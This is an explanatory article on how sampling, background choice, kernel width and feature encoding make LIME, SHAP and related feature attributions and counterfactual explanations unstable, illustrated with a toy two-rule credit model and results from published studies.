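# How Reliable Are Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Built from Few Alternatives?

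## How these explanations compare a case with alternatives

Explanation methods for machine learning give a reason for a trained model's output, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or the label on a photograph. They are needed because many models, especially neural networks, are too complex for anyone to find the reason by inspecting their internal numbers. Many of these methods instead compare the model's output for the case at hand with its outputs for other inputs, and compute the explanation from the differences.

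A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows the feature attribution for an image or a text as colours over the pixels or words. A counterfactual explanation states changes to the input that would have led the model to a different output, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been 40,000. These explanations are usually local, meaning that each concerns one output for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

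### The common scheme

A program computes these explanations from a model f, an input x and a set of alternatives. An alternative is any input other than x on which the program runs f for comparison, or at which it takes the gradient of f (the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes a little). Some alternatives are real cases, such as earlier loan applications. Others are artificial, such as a copy of a photograph with one patch painted grey, or a loan application that combines one person's income with another person's savings. The program then summarizes the outputs on the alternatives, and their distance from f(x), in the explanation. A different set of alternatives can produce a different explanation even when f and x stay the same.

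In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 published methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it and observing the model. They include LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe (such as one prediction or the error over a dataset), and how to summarise the observations into a result for each feature. Covert and colleagues recombined these choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with one where a single circumstance and the effect are both missing.

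Removing a feature is complicated because most models need a value in every field. A few methods train a separate model without the feature. The rest replace its value with another. One source of replacement values is a baseline, a single alternative that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Another is a background sample, a set of data rows from which the program takes values.

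An explanation that uses only the gradient at x, with no replacement, can miss a variable's effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At 2 the gradient is zero, so the variable gets no credit, although the output is higher than it was at 0. They instead compare x with a baseline some distance away, and argue that people do much the same when they blame a cause, by comparing it with its absence.

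### A credit model with two rules

A simple model approves a loan if the applicant has an income of at least 40 or savings of at least 20 (both in thousands), and refuses it otherwise. Nora has an income of 30 and savings of 5, so the model refuses her. How much of the refusal is due to her income or her savings depends on the alternative her case is compared with.

| Alternative (income, savings) | Model's decision | Part due to income | Part due to savings |
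|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 5) | approval | all | none |
| (30, 25) | approval | none | all |
| (35, 10) | refusal | none | none |
| (50, 25) | approval | half | half |

Income explains why the model refuses Nora but approves the applicant at (50, 5), since the two differ in nothing else. Savings likewise explain why it approves the applicant at (30, 25). The applicant at (35, 10) has more of both than Nora, but the model refuses that applicant too, so there is no difference in outcome to explain.

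The last row needs a convention for dividing the difference between income and savings. If we start from (50, 25) and replace only the income with Nora's, the savings are still enough for approval. If we replace only the savings with hers, the income is still enough. The model refuses only when we replace both. The halves in the table are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A method that changes one of Nora's own features at a time would attribute the whole difference to each feature, because an income of 50 or savings of 25 would each be enough for her to be approved.

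The model would have approved Nora's loan if her income had been 40, or if her savings had been 20. These two counterfactual explanations are equally true, but if a program displays only one, Nora does not learn about the other way to get the loan.

Paul has the same income as Nora, 30, but savings of 25. The model approves him and would do so at any income. "Income is important" was a fair description of Nora's refusal compared with the alternative (50, 5), but it does not apply to Paul's approval.

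### Sampling error, reference choice and scope

Suppose the bank compares Nora with its approved applicants, of whom 60% look like (50, 5) and 40% like (30, 25). Averaged over all of them, the attribution is −0.6 for income and −0.4 for savings, which add up to −1, the gap between a refusal (0) and an approval (1). A program that draws only five approved applicants at random will get a majority like (30, 25) about 32% of the time, and will then rank savings first. With 100 draws this happens less than 2% of the time, and with 1,000 practically never. This variation is sampling error, which comes from drawing a finite random set of alternatives and shrinks as the program draws more.

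The sampling error can also be measured. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that for a class of methods, the attribution against a set of alternatives equals the average of the attributions against each one. A 95% confidence interval is then the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual attributions and N is their number. With 100 sampled alternatives, the interval for Nora's income runs from about −0.70 to −0.50, and four times as many alternatives would halve its width.

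Estimates can be much less reliable for real models than for this one. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. With 100 alternatives, the hour of the day received an attribution of −10 rentals, with an interval from −36 to 15. On the full test set the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the estimate from 100 alternatives probably had the wrong sign. The small average was also a little misleading, because the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the separate comparisons, but the values spread widely on both sides of zero and largely cancelled out.

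Reference choice is the decision about which population or baseline to compare with. Suppose that at another branch of Nora's bank, only 20% of approved applicants look like (50, 5) and 80% look like (30, 25). Compared with that branch, her attributions are −0.2 for income and −0.8 for savings, which reverses the ranking. A million draws from either branch would give precise attributions for that branch but would not show which branch to use. More draws also would not help a program that samples only applicants close to Nora, with incomes of 25 to 35 and savings of up to 10. The model refuses all of them, so neither feature will ever seem to matter.

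Merrick and Taly isolate this effect in a toy example that they computed exactly, so the results contain no sampling error. A removal company's model recommends only men who are good lifters. In the company's data, 90% of applicants are men and half are good lifters. Comparing a man who lifts well with these applicants assigns 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting, because most of the applicants are also men. Comparing him with an equal mix of all four combinations of the two features assigns 0.375 to each feature. Anyone checking the model for sex discrimination would get quite different impressions from the two results.

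In a less artificial case from the same work, a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club turned down a high-income borrower. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00 in a comparison with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in a comparison with accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts received the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. These shifts are small, but the confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.001, so more sampling would not have removed them. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applications because a refused borrower wants to know how the application differed from successful ones. More generally, they want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references deliberately, whereas existing methods treat them as an implementation detail.

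Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the background distribution is part of the quantity that the program estimates. Condensing a large background into a few cluster centres, a common way to save time, therefore changes the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. More computation can still help, because a program can repeat the explanation against several populations and show how much the result changes, but someone has to decide which population fits the question.

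Scope is the range of other inputs for which an explanation remains true. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, want the developers of every explanation method to state its scope, which may be a single prediction, a subgroup of cases or the whole model. "An income of 40 would have been enough" holds for every refused applicant, because the model refuses only people who fall short on both income and savings. "Raising income can change the decision" fails for Paul and everyone else with savings of 20 or more. Even an exact attribution for Nora, computed against the most sensible reference, would not let her or the bank work out that savings limit. Finding it requires running the model on people unlike Nora. This is easy with two features, but with dozens the combinations multiply, and charting them amounts to explaining the whole model.

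### How many alternatives programs use

The number of alternatives is usually a default setting that few users have reason to change. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the case, and its documentation lists separate default numbers of copies for tables and images. A library from the DEEL project includes a version of LIME with a far lower default. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, uses a background sample of at most 100 rows by default, according to its documentation, while the R package *kernelshap* uses 200. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at points on a straight line from a baseline to the input, and Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page lists the defaults for one widely used implementation. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality...*, tested several sample sizes for heatmaps made by covering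 parts of a photograph.

| Method | What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, tabular data | altered copies of the case | 5,000 | LIME |
| LIME, images | altered copies of the image | 1,000 | LIME |
| LIME, another library | altered copies of the case | 150 | DEEL |
| SHAP, tabular data | background rows | at most 100 | SHAP |
| Kernel SHAP in R | background rows | 200 | *kernelshap* |
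| Kernel SHAP | re-evaluations of the model | 2 × features + 2,048 | SHAP |
| Integrated gradients, default | baselines; steps on the line | 1 (all zeros); 50 | Captum |
| Integrated gradients, original paper | steps on the line | usually 20 to 300 | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Heatmaps from covered images | altered images | 50, 400, and 4,000 or 8,000 | Pihlgren and Främling |

Counterfactual generators do not fit this kind of count very well. They search for an input that produces a different output, and the number of inputs they try depends on how the search goes. The applicant typically sees only one or a few results.

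The rows of the table are not comparable with one another either. Kernel SHAP, the variant of SHAP that works with any model, averages over the background rows at each re-evaluation. With 20 features and 100 background rows, the default settings give 2,088 re-evaluations and about 209,000 altered inputs, but every replacement value comes from the same 100 people. More re-evaluations lower the variance, as the SHAP documentation correctly states, but they do not reduce the variation due to which 100 people were drawn. The documentation also describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 background rows as reasonable choices. Hwang and colleagues used 100 in their tests because SHAP's official tutorials widely use that number.

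The steps in integrated gradients approximate an integral and are not a random sample. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and using more steps if they do not. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. The input is still compared with only one baseline, however many steps are used.

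Pihlgren and Främling offer some evidence on how much the number of alternatives matters for images. They scored each heatmap by covering the photograph bit by bit, once starting from the least influential pixels and once from the most influential, and taking the difference in the model's average confidence between the two runs. This score is a proxy for quality and involves no human judges. When they covered segments at random and computed the attributions as LIME does, the average score rose from 6.8% with 50 altered images to 24.1% with 400, but only to 25.8% with 4,000 or 8,000. The score was 15.6% with 400 images chosen by another method, which starts with images in which almost everything or almost nothing is covered.

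## LIME on one breast-cancer record

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is designed to work with any classifier, since it uses only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a case. LIME draws these copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations of the same record can differ between runs. They used a public dataset of 569 breast tumours from Wisconsin, with 30 measurements for each tumour, such as "mean radius" and "worst area". They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the records to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. The forest had 500 trees and classified about 95% of the remaining records correctly. They then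 picked one of the remaining records at random and ran LIME on it many times.

### How LIME gets from a record to five coefficients

For a table of numbers, LIME works in five steps:

1. It draws artificial copies of the record with random feature values, by default from a normal distribution with the same spread as the training data.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy lies from the record.
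4. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from only a few of the features.
5. It reports the coefficients of those features, largest first.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum over all the copies z as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the forest's output for a copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the record and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at distance 2σ.

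LIME selects five of the 30 features using LASSO, a form of regression that can add features one at a time, starting with the one that correlates most strongly with the output. LIME keeps the first five and refits their coefficients by least squares. Finding the best five by trying every combination would require fitting 142,506 linear models.

The kernel width determines how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes. For Nora, the refused loan applicant, a narrow kernel has the same effect as comparing her only with applicants close to her, and neither income nor savings seems to matter. A wide kernel includes copies above the income and savings limits, so both features get positive coefficients.

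Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a random forest that classified wines. Their paper, *S-LIME*, describes a different method with the same name. Changing the kernel width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and a width of 0.1 set every coefficient to zero because nearly all the weight fell on the case itself. A forest's output stays constant within small regions and jumps between them, so its slope is zero at almost any point. Narrowing the kernel around the breast-cancer record therefore does not lead to a "true" set of local coefficients.

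### Repeated runs on the same record

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on their record, with 1,000 copies and five features in each run. Only the random draws differed between runs. Three features appeared every time, although not always in the same order, and the other two varied from run to run.

They also compared the lists from 20 runs in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They repeated the comparison for 50 breast-cancer records and for 50 patients in a harder task, in which a neural network predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points).

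| Features compared | The one record | 50 breast-cancer records | 50 sepsis records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| First two | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| First three | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| First four | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

For this record, the same two features always ranked in the top two. The score of 0.61 for first place means that one of them ranked first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in five. The score of 0.66 for the first four features reflects much more disagreement, even though it is similar, because two lists of four that share three features already score 0.6. Only about 15% of the pairs of runs can therefore have matched on the fourth feature.

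This record is a poor guide to how often the top feature changes, since the average score for first place over 50 records was 0.90. The experiment also used only 1,000 copies, while LIME draws 5,000 by default for tables. Other tests have found LIME fairly steady. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten explanations for each of 100 images, and the rankings of the ten most influential patches had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement.

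Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. But the weighting also means fewer copies influence the fit, which makes the coefficients noisier. The sepsis results suggest their description does not hold for models with hundreds of features.

### How often two close coefficients swap places

Suppose two measurements would have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28 with unlimited copies. Suppose also that with 1,000 copies, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has an average of 0.02 and a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071. The wrong measurement comes first when this difference is below zero, which happens in about 39% of runs.

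The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. The two measurements would still swap places in about 26% of runs with LIME's default of 5,000 copies, 19% with 10,000, and only about 0.2% with 100,000. Both coefficients come from the same copies, however, so their errors are not fully independent. Swaps will be rarer than these percentages if the errors tend to go in the same direction, and more common if they tend to go in opposite directions.

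The forest always gives the same output for the same copy, so the variation comes from the fit. A linear model cannot reproduce the jumps in the forest's output, so the best approximation depends on where the copies fall. LASSO adds some variation even when the model being explained is exactly linear. Zhou and colleagues tested LASSO on a noise-free linear function of three independent features with coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples, it selected the feature with coefficient 0.7 before the one with 0.75 in about 20% of runs.

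### Three sources of uncertainty

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) identify three sources of uncertainty in LIME. The first is the random draw of copies. The second is the choice of settings, such as how many copies to draw and how far to spread them. The third is variation between inputs, because LIME can make the same model look credible on one input and arbitrary on another.

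To test the settings, Zhang and colleagues generated data with eight features and divided it into six regions. Three features determined which region a point belonged to, and in some regions a different set of three determined its label. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on a point from each region. In three regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that determined the label within them. When they reduced the spread of the copies tenfold for one of these points, LIME picked up the three features that determined the label there. Drawing more copies at the original spread would probably only have made LIME choose the separating features more consistently. This is a problem of reference choice, and the better spread depends on whether the user wants to know about the point or the wider data.

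The test of variation between inputs used a classifier that sorted online posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, which makes the classifier look sensible. For another, it chose mostly uninformative words. Someone who saw only the first explanation would overrate the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a case that they consider trustworthy. They had no access to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk levels. In 50 runs on each of two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They conclude that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. The stable result is good evidence that more copies would not change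 the list, but it is weak evidence about COMPAS, because an imitation can reproduce the same scores using different features.

### Remedies and their costs

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME (for "stabilized LIME"), checks during the run whether it has enough copies. Each time LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and tests whether the same one would probably lead in a fresh run. If not, it calculates how many copies the test would need, draws them and starts again. The new number is n × (Z₁/Z₂)², where n is the current number of copies, Z₁ is the number of standard errors the test requires between the candidates and Z₂ is the number observed. S-LIME applies this to correlations, but the arithmetic also works for the coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28. Because both the current run and the fresh one vary, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.071 to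 0.10, and the gap of 0.02 is only 0.2 standard errors. A test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so S-LIME would need about 68,000 copies.

With a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME gave the same first four features in all 20 runs on the breast-cancer record. The fifth varied between "mean radius" and "worst concave points", which have nearly equal effects near this record. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them. In that case, S-LIME stops testing at the limit and returns its last result, so the user may not learn that the ranking was almost a tie.

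The computing time depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies. At that rate, even 100,000 copies, the limit Zhou and colleagues set for the sepsis model, would take about a minute. But explaining one prediction from an image network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes, so using many times more copies would be impractical for such a network.

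*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) proposes BayesLIME, which reports how uncertain each coefficient is. It computes a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the method's assumptions hold. For the two measurements above, the intervals would be roughly 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.18 to 0.38, so either measurement could have the larger coefficient. Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 copies and checked them against coefficients from 10,000 copies. The intervals contained those coefficients 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.

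BayesLIME can also estimate how many more copies it needs for an interval of a given width. The number varies a lot between cases, ranging from 200 to 20,000 for images of the handwritten digit 4 at the stricter levels of certainty. To save time, BayesLIME can run the model mainly on copies whose outputs the linear fit predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, this gave a stable result after a couple of hundred model runs, compared with more than 1,000 for random copies.

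Slack and colleagues checked the intervals against the coefficients LIME produces from more copies, so the intervals cover only sampling error. A linear model that fits badly can still have a narrow interval around its coefficient, and they acknowledge that BayesLIME may fail where the model being explained is highly non-linear near the case.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) adjusts the kernel width instead. A wider kernel gives weight to more copies over a larger range, so the coefficients vary less between runs, but the linear model usually fits less well. The user chooses a minimum quality of fit, such as accounting for 90% of the weighted variation in the outputs, and the program searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. For two people in a US health survey, the search took 123 and 147 seconds. One of them needed a narrower kernel and got a less stable explanation,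 probably because the model being explained was less linear around that person.

OptiLIME gains stability by describing a larger neighbourhood, which may not be the one the user asked about. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not make LIME more stable at any given width.

A user can also get the same explanation every time by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that LIME draws the same copies. *Green LIME* (2025) mentions this as the exception to LIME's variation between runs. A fixed seed makes an explanation reproducible, but the coefficients are as uncertain as before. In the example with 1,000 copies, LIME ranks the wrong measurement first for about 39% of all possible seeds, and a user who always uses the same seed will not find out whether it is one of them. A user could even try several seeds and keep the most convenient explanation.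 Running LIME with several seeds and reporting the spread would show the variation.

Despite these remedies, *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the kernel width and the variation between runs among LIME's limitations. A survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), found available code for only about half of them.

### The effect of encoding

An explanation can also change with how a programmer encodes a feature, for example as an exact age or an age group. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared this effect with the sampling noise of LIME and SHAP. He trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. He then replaced each exact age with the midpoint of an age group, without retraining the model, using three, five or ten groups and two ways of drawing the boundaries. In one version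 with three groups, everyone under 41.3 counted as 29.2 years old. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people under all six encodings.

Patel first ran each method repeatedly on the original ages, changing only the seed, to measure sampling noise. On a common scale, LIME's result for age varied about five times as much as SHAP's. In all six encoded versions, SHAP's result changed by 2.4 to 59 times its sampling noise. LIME's result changed by more than its noise in only two versions, both with three age groups. Without this comparison, all six changes in LIME's result could have been mistaken for effects of the encoding.

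This does not make LIME the more robust method. Its noise may hide a real effect, or its linear model may smooth over the steps between age groups. SHAP also has to divide any change in the model's output among the features, while LIME can absorb part of it in the constant term of its linear model. The new encodings changed the forest's input, and 0.8% to 5.8% of its predictions switched class.

The rankings hardly changed. For both methods, the top three features were the same before and after the encoding in the median case. LIME's full rankings under the old and new encodings had a median correlation of at least 0.986, compared with 0.944 between two runs on the original ages. The higher figure is partly due to using the same seed for both encodings, which hides variation. Patel tested only one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the figures may not carry over to other models.

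To run the test, Patel had to switch off LIME's default encoding, which sorts the values of each numerical feature into four groups of equal size. With this encoding, a coefficient describes the effect of being in the same group as the case. The number of groups can change the coefficients a great deal. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives an example of a linear model with ten features, where using five groups instead of four brought all the coefficients close to zero. This result held both in theory and in 100 simulated runs with 5,000 copies each, so more copies would not help.

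For example, suppose a model's output rises steadily with a feature whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. If the values are split into five equal groups, the middle group runs from −2 to 2, and the average output inside it is the same as the average outside it. A case in that group gets a coefficient of about zero, although the model depends on the feature everywhere. With four equal groups, none has the same average as the rest, so the coefficient is not zero.

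## SHAP on refused credit applications

Unlike LIME, SHAP estimates an exactly defined quantity, the Shapley value. Each combination of model, applicant and background sample has only one correct set of Shapley values. But programs usually draw the background sample at random, and many also estimate the values from a random subset of the calculations, so two runs can produce different explanations for the same refusal.

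### Shapley values for a refused applicant

A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's own values. The program fills in the other features from the background rows, and the value of the coalition is the model's average output over those rows:

v(S) = average over background rows z of f(x_S, z_rest)

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values for the features in coalition S, and z_rest for row z's values for all other features. The empty coalition's value is the model's average output over the background rows, and the full coalition's value is the model's output for the applicant.

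The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in v when that feature joins, taken over all the orders in which the features could join one after another:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and d is the number of features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley values add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.

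Nora, whom the two-rule credit model refused, has only two features, so there are two orders and the formula for income becomes:

φ(income) = ½ [v(income) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(savings)]

| Background row | v(none) | v(income) | v(savings) | v(both) | φ(income) | φ(savings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (30, 25) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (50, 25) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ |

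The attributions match the earlier comparisons of Nora with these three applicants. For (50, 25), each feature gets half of the attribution because the refusal occurs only when the second feature is added, and each feature is added second in half of the orders.

An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and the program has to run the model on every background row to get each value. Two features have four coalitions, ten have 1,024 and sixteen have 65,536. When there are too many, Kernel SHAP takes a random sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every coalition were used. The result can therefore depend on which background rows and which coalitions were randomly drawn.

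### Five runs for every applicant

Hwang and colleagues measured how much the explanations vary on four public datasets, two of them about credit. The German Credit models separate good credit risks from bad ones, and the Give Me Some Credit models predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years.

| Dataset | People | Features | People explained | Share with the predicted outcome |
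|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 198 | 29.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 6.7% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 79 | 33.2% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 9,192 | 43.7% |

They trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They then ran Kernel SHAP five times for each person, with the same model but a new background sample of 100 rows each time. Five runs make ten pairs per person, so the Give Me Some Credit dataset gave 90,000 comparisons for each model. Permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by adding the features in random orders, gave similar results.

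Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement in three ways. The Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions reflects changes in the size of the attributions. The top-three distance is one minus the Jaccard index of the three largest features, so it is 0 if two runs share all three, 0.5 if they share two, 0.8 if they share one and 1 if they share none. Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings and gives more weight to the top ranks.

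Some disagreement is inevitable, so they compared each measure with the level that a random process would produce. For the Euclidean distance, the process spreads a total attribution of 0.4 randomly over the features, with most of it going to the top third on average. For the rankings, it makes two slightly shuffled copies of one ranking and compares them. The shuffling follows a Mallows model, in which each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by q. They tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.5 and used the lowest average distance as the reference level.

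Some reference levels are easier to exceed than others. For the top three features in German Credit, the level is 0.298, but the smallest possible distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the top three exceeds the level. The level for the Euclidean distance is much harder to exceed. For ten features, Hwang and colleagues' formula gives a level of at least 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, attributions from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those based on the full training data. Unsurprisingly, the share of pairs above the Euclidean level rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

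### How often the main reasons changed

FT-Transformer gave applicant 187 in the German Credit dataset a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Two SHAP runs on this prediction had none of their top three features in common. One ranked the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
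|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

An applicant might ask for a smaller loan after seeing only the first of those explanations, or try to save more after seeing only the second.

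Applicant 187 is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of an applicant's "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has none, while the median applicant in German Credit has three.

The next table covers everyone whose FT-Transformer predictions were explained using random background rows. The leading-feature figures for ACS Income were not reported.

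| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

In German Credit and Diabetes, most changes were lower on the list, and the leading feature nearly always stayed the same. In Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A lender that gave each applicant only the most important factor would often have given a different one on another run.

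However, the 42.9% is an average over all 9,000 people. A lender would probably accept most of them, since only 6.7% of the borrowers in the data fell seriously behind. The rate for refused applicants could be higher or lower.

Choosing the background rows more carefully helped only a little. CTE ("compress then explain") selects 100 rows that resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced how often the leading feature changed from 42.9% to 32.0%. Across all five models and three ways of selecting real rows, between 10% and 65% of pairs on this dataset differed in their top three features.

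Disagreement was also common in a medical dataset with 278 features, where Hwang and colleagues limited each explanation to ten of them. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

They also kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. On the two smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, probably because models vary more when trained on less data. On the two larger datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more.

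Hwang and colleagues could not fully control which coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled, because the seed that should fix the sample does not work. They therefore do not attribute all of the variation to the background rows. This limitation matters most for German Credit, where Kernel SHAP used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Even when all 790 training rows served as the background, 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks still had different top three features. The other three datasets have at most ten features, so Kernel SHAP could use every coalition. The changes on Give Me Some Credit therefore probably come almost entirely from the background rows.

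Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference levels depend on assumptions they chose, and that they studied only 100 background rows in depth.

### Confident predictions with unstable explanations

A model's confidence depends only on its output for the applicant, but the explanation also depends on the model's outputs for mixtures of the applicant and the background rows. The two-rule model refuses Nora with complete certainty, yet the ranking of her two features reverses in about a third of runs that use five random approved applicants as the background.

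Confident predictions can also leave very small gaps between features' attributions. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 2% probability of default and the background average is 7%. The attributions must then add up to −0.05. If there are ten features and their attributions all have the same sign, they average −0.005 each, and two features with −0.008 and −0.007 can easily swap places in the ranking.

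Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, so confidence carries some information about stability. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Small gaps between the attributions would explain this, although the study did not test this directly.

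### Steadier answers to a different question

The k-means algorithm sorts the training rows into groups and represents each group by its centre. Using these centres as the background makes the explanations vary much less between runs, because the algorithm works from all the training rows and finds similar centres each time.

But comparing the applicant with the centres changes the coalition values. Suppose Nora's bank condenses its approved applicants, 60% of whom are like (50, 5) and 40% like (30, 25), into a single centre. The average is (42, 13). The version of K-means that Hwang and colleagues tested rounds each number to the nearest value in the data, which gives (50, 5). Every run then attributes −1 to income and 0 to savings, whereas the full set of approved applicants gives −0.6 and −0.4. Two centres would give the right answer here. For the 36,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit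 training data, even 100 centres lose a lot of detail.

Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used the full training data as the background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons when K-means chose the background, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows. Across the five models, the Euclidean distances from the full-background explanations were about three to eight times as large for K-means as for random rows. The evidence is clearest for the tree models, because the neural networks' outputs did not always match between the sampled and full-background runs.

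A lender could still decide to compare applicants with 100 typical borrowers, but it would have to describe the explanation that way.

Balancing the background data also changes what the attributions explain. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) describes background data as prior information about the population and presents a strategy for balancing it. If Nora's bank compared her with equal numbers of approved and refused applicants, her attributions would add up to −0.5 instead of −1.

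### Larger backgrounds

Hwang and colleagues found that, for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 random rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the share fell to almost zero when they used all 313 training rows.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested larger backgrounds on records of 44,918 intensive care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital, then explained its predictions for 13,476 of the admissions with Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds.

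In theory, using ten times as many rows reduces the variance of an attribution to about a tenth. When the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,000, the variance fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate. Across all 21 features, it fell by a factor of 5 to 23.
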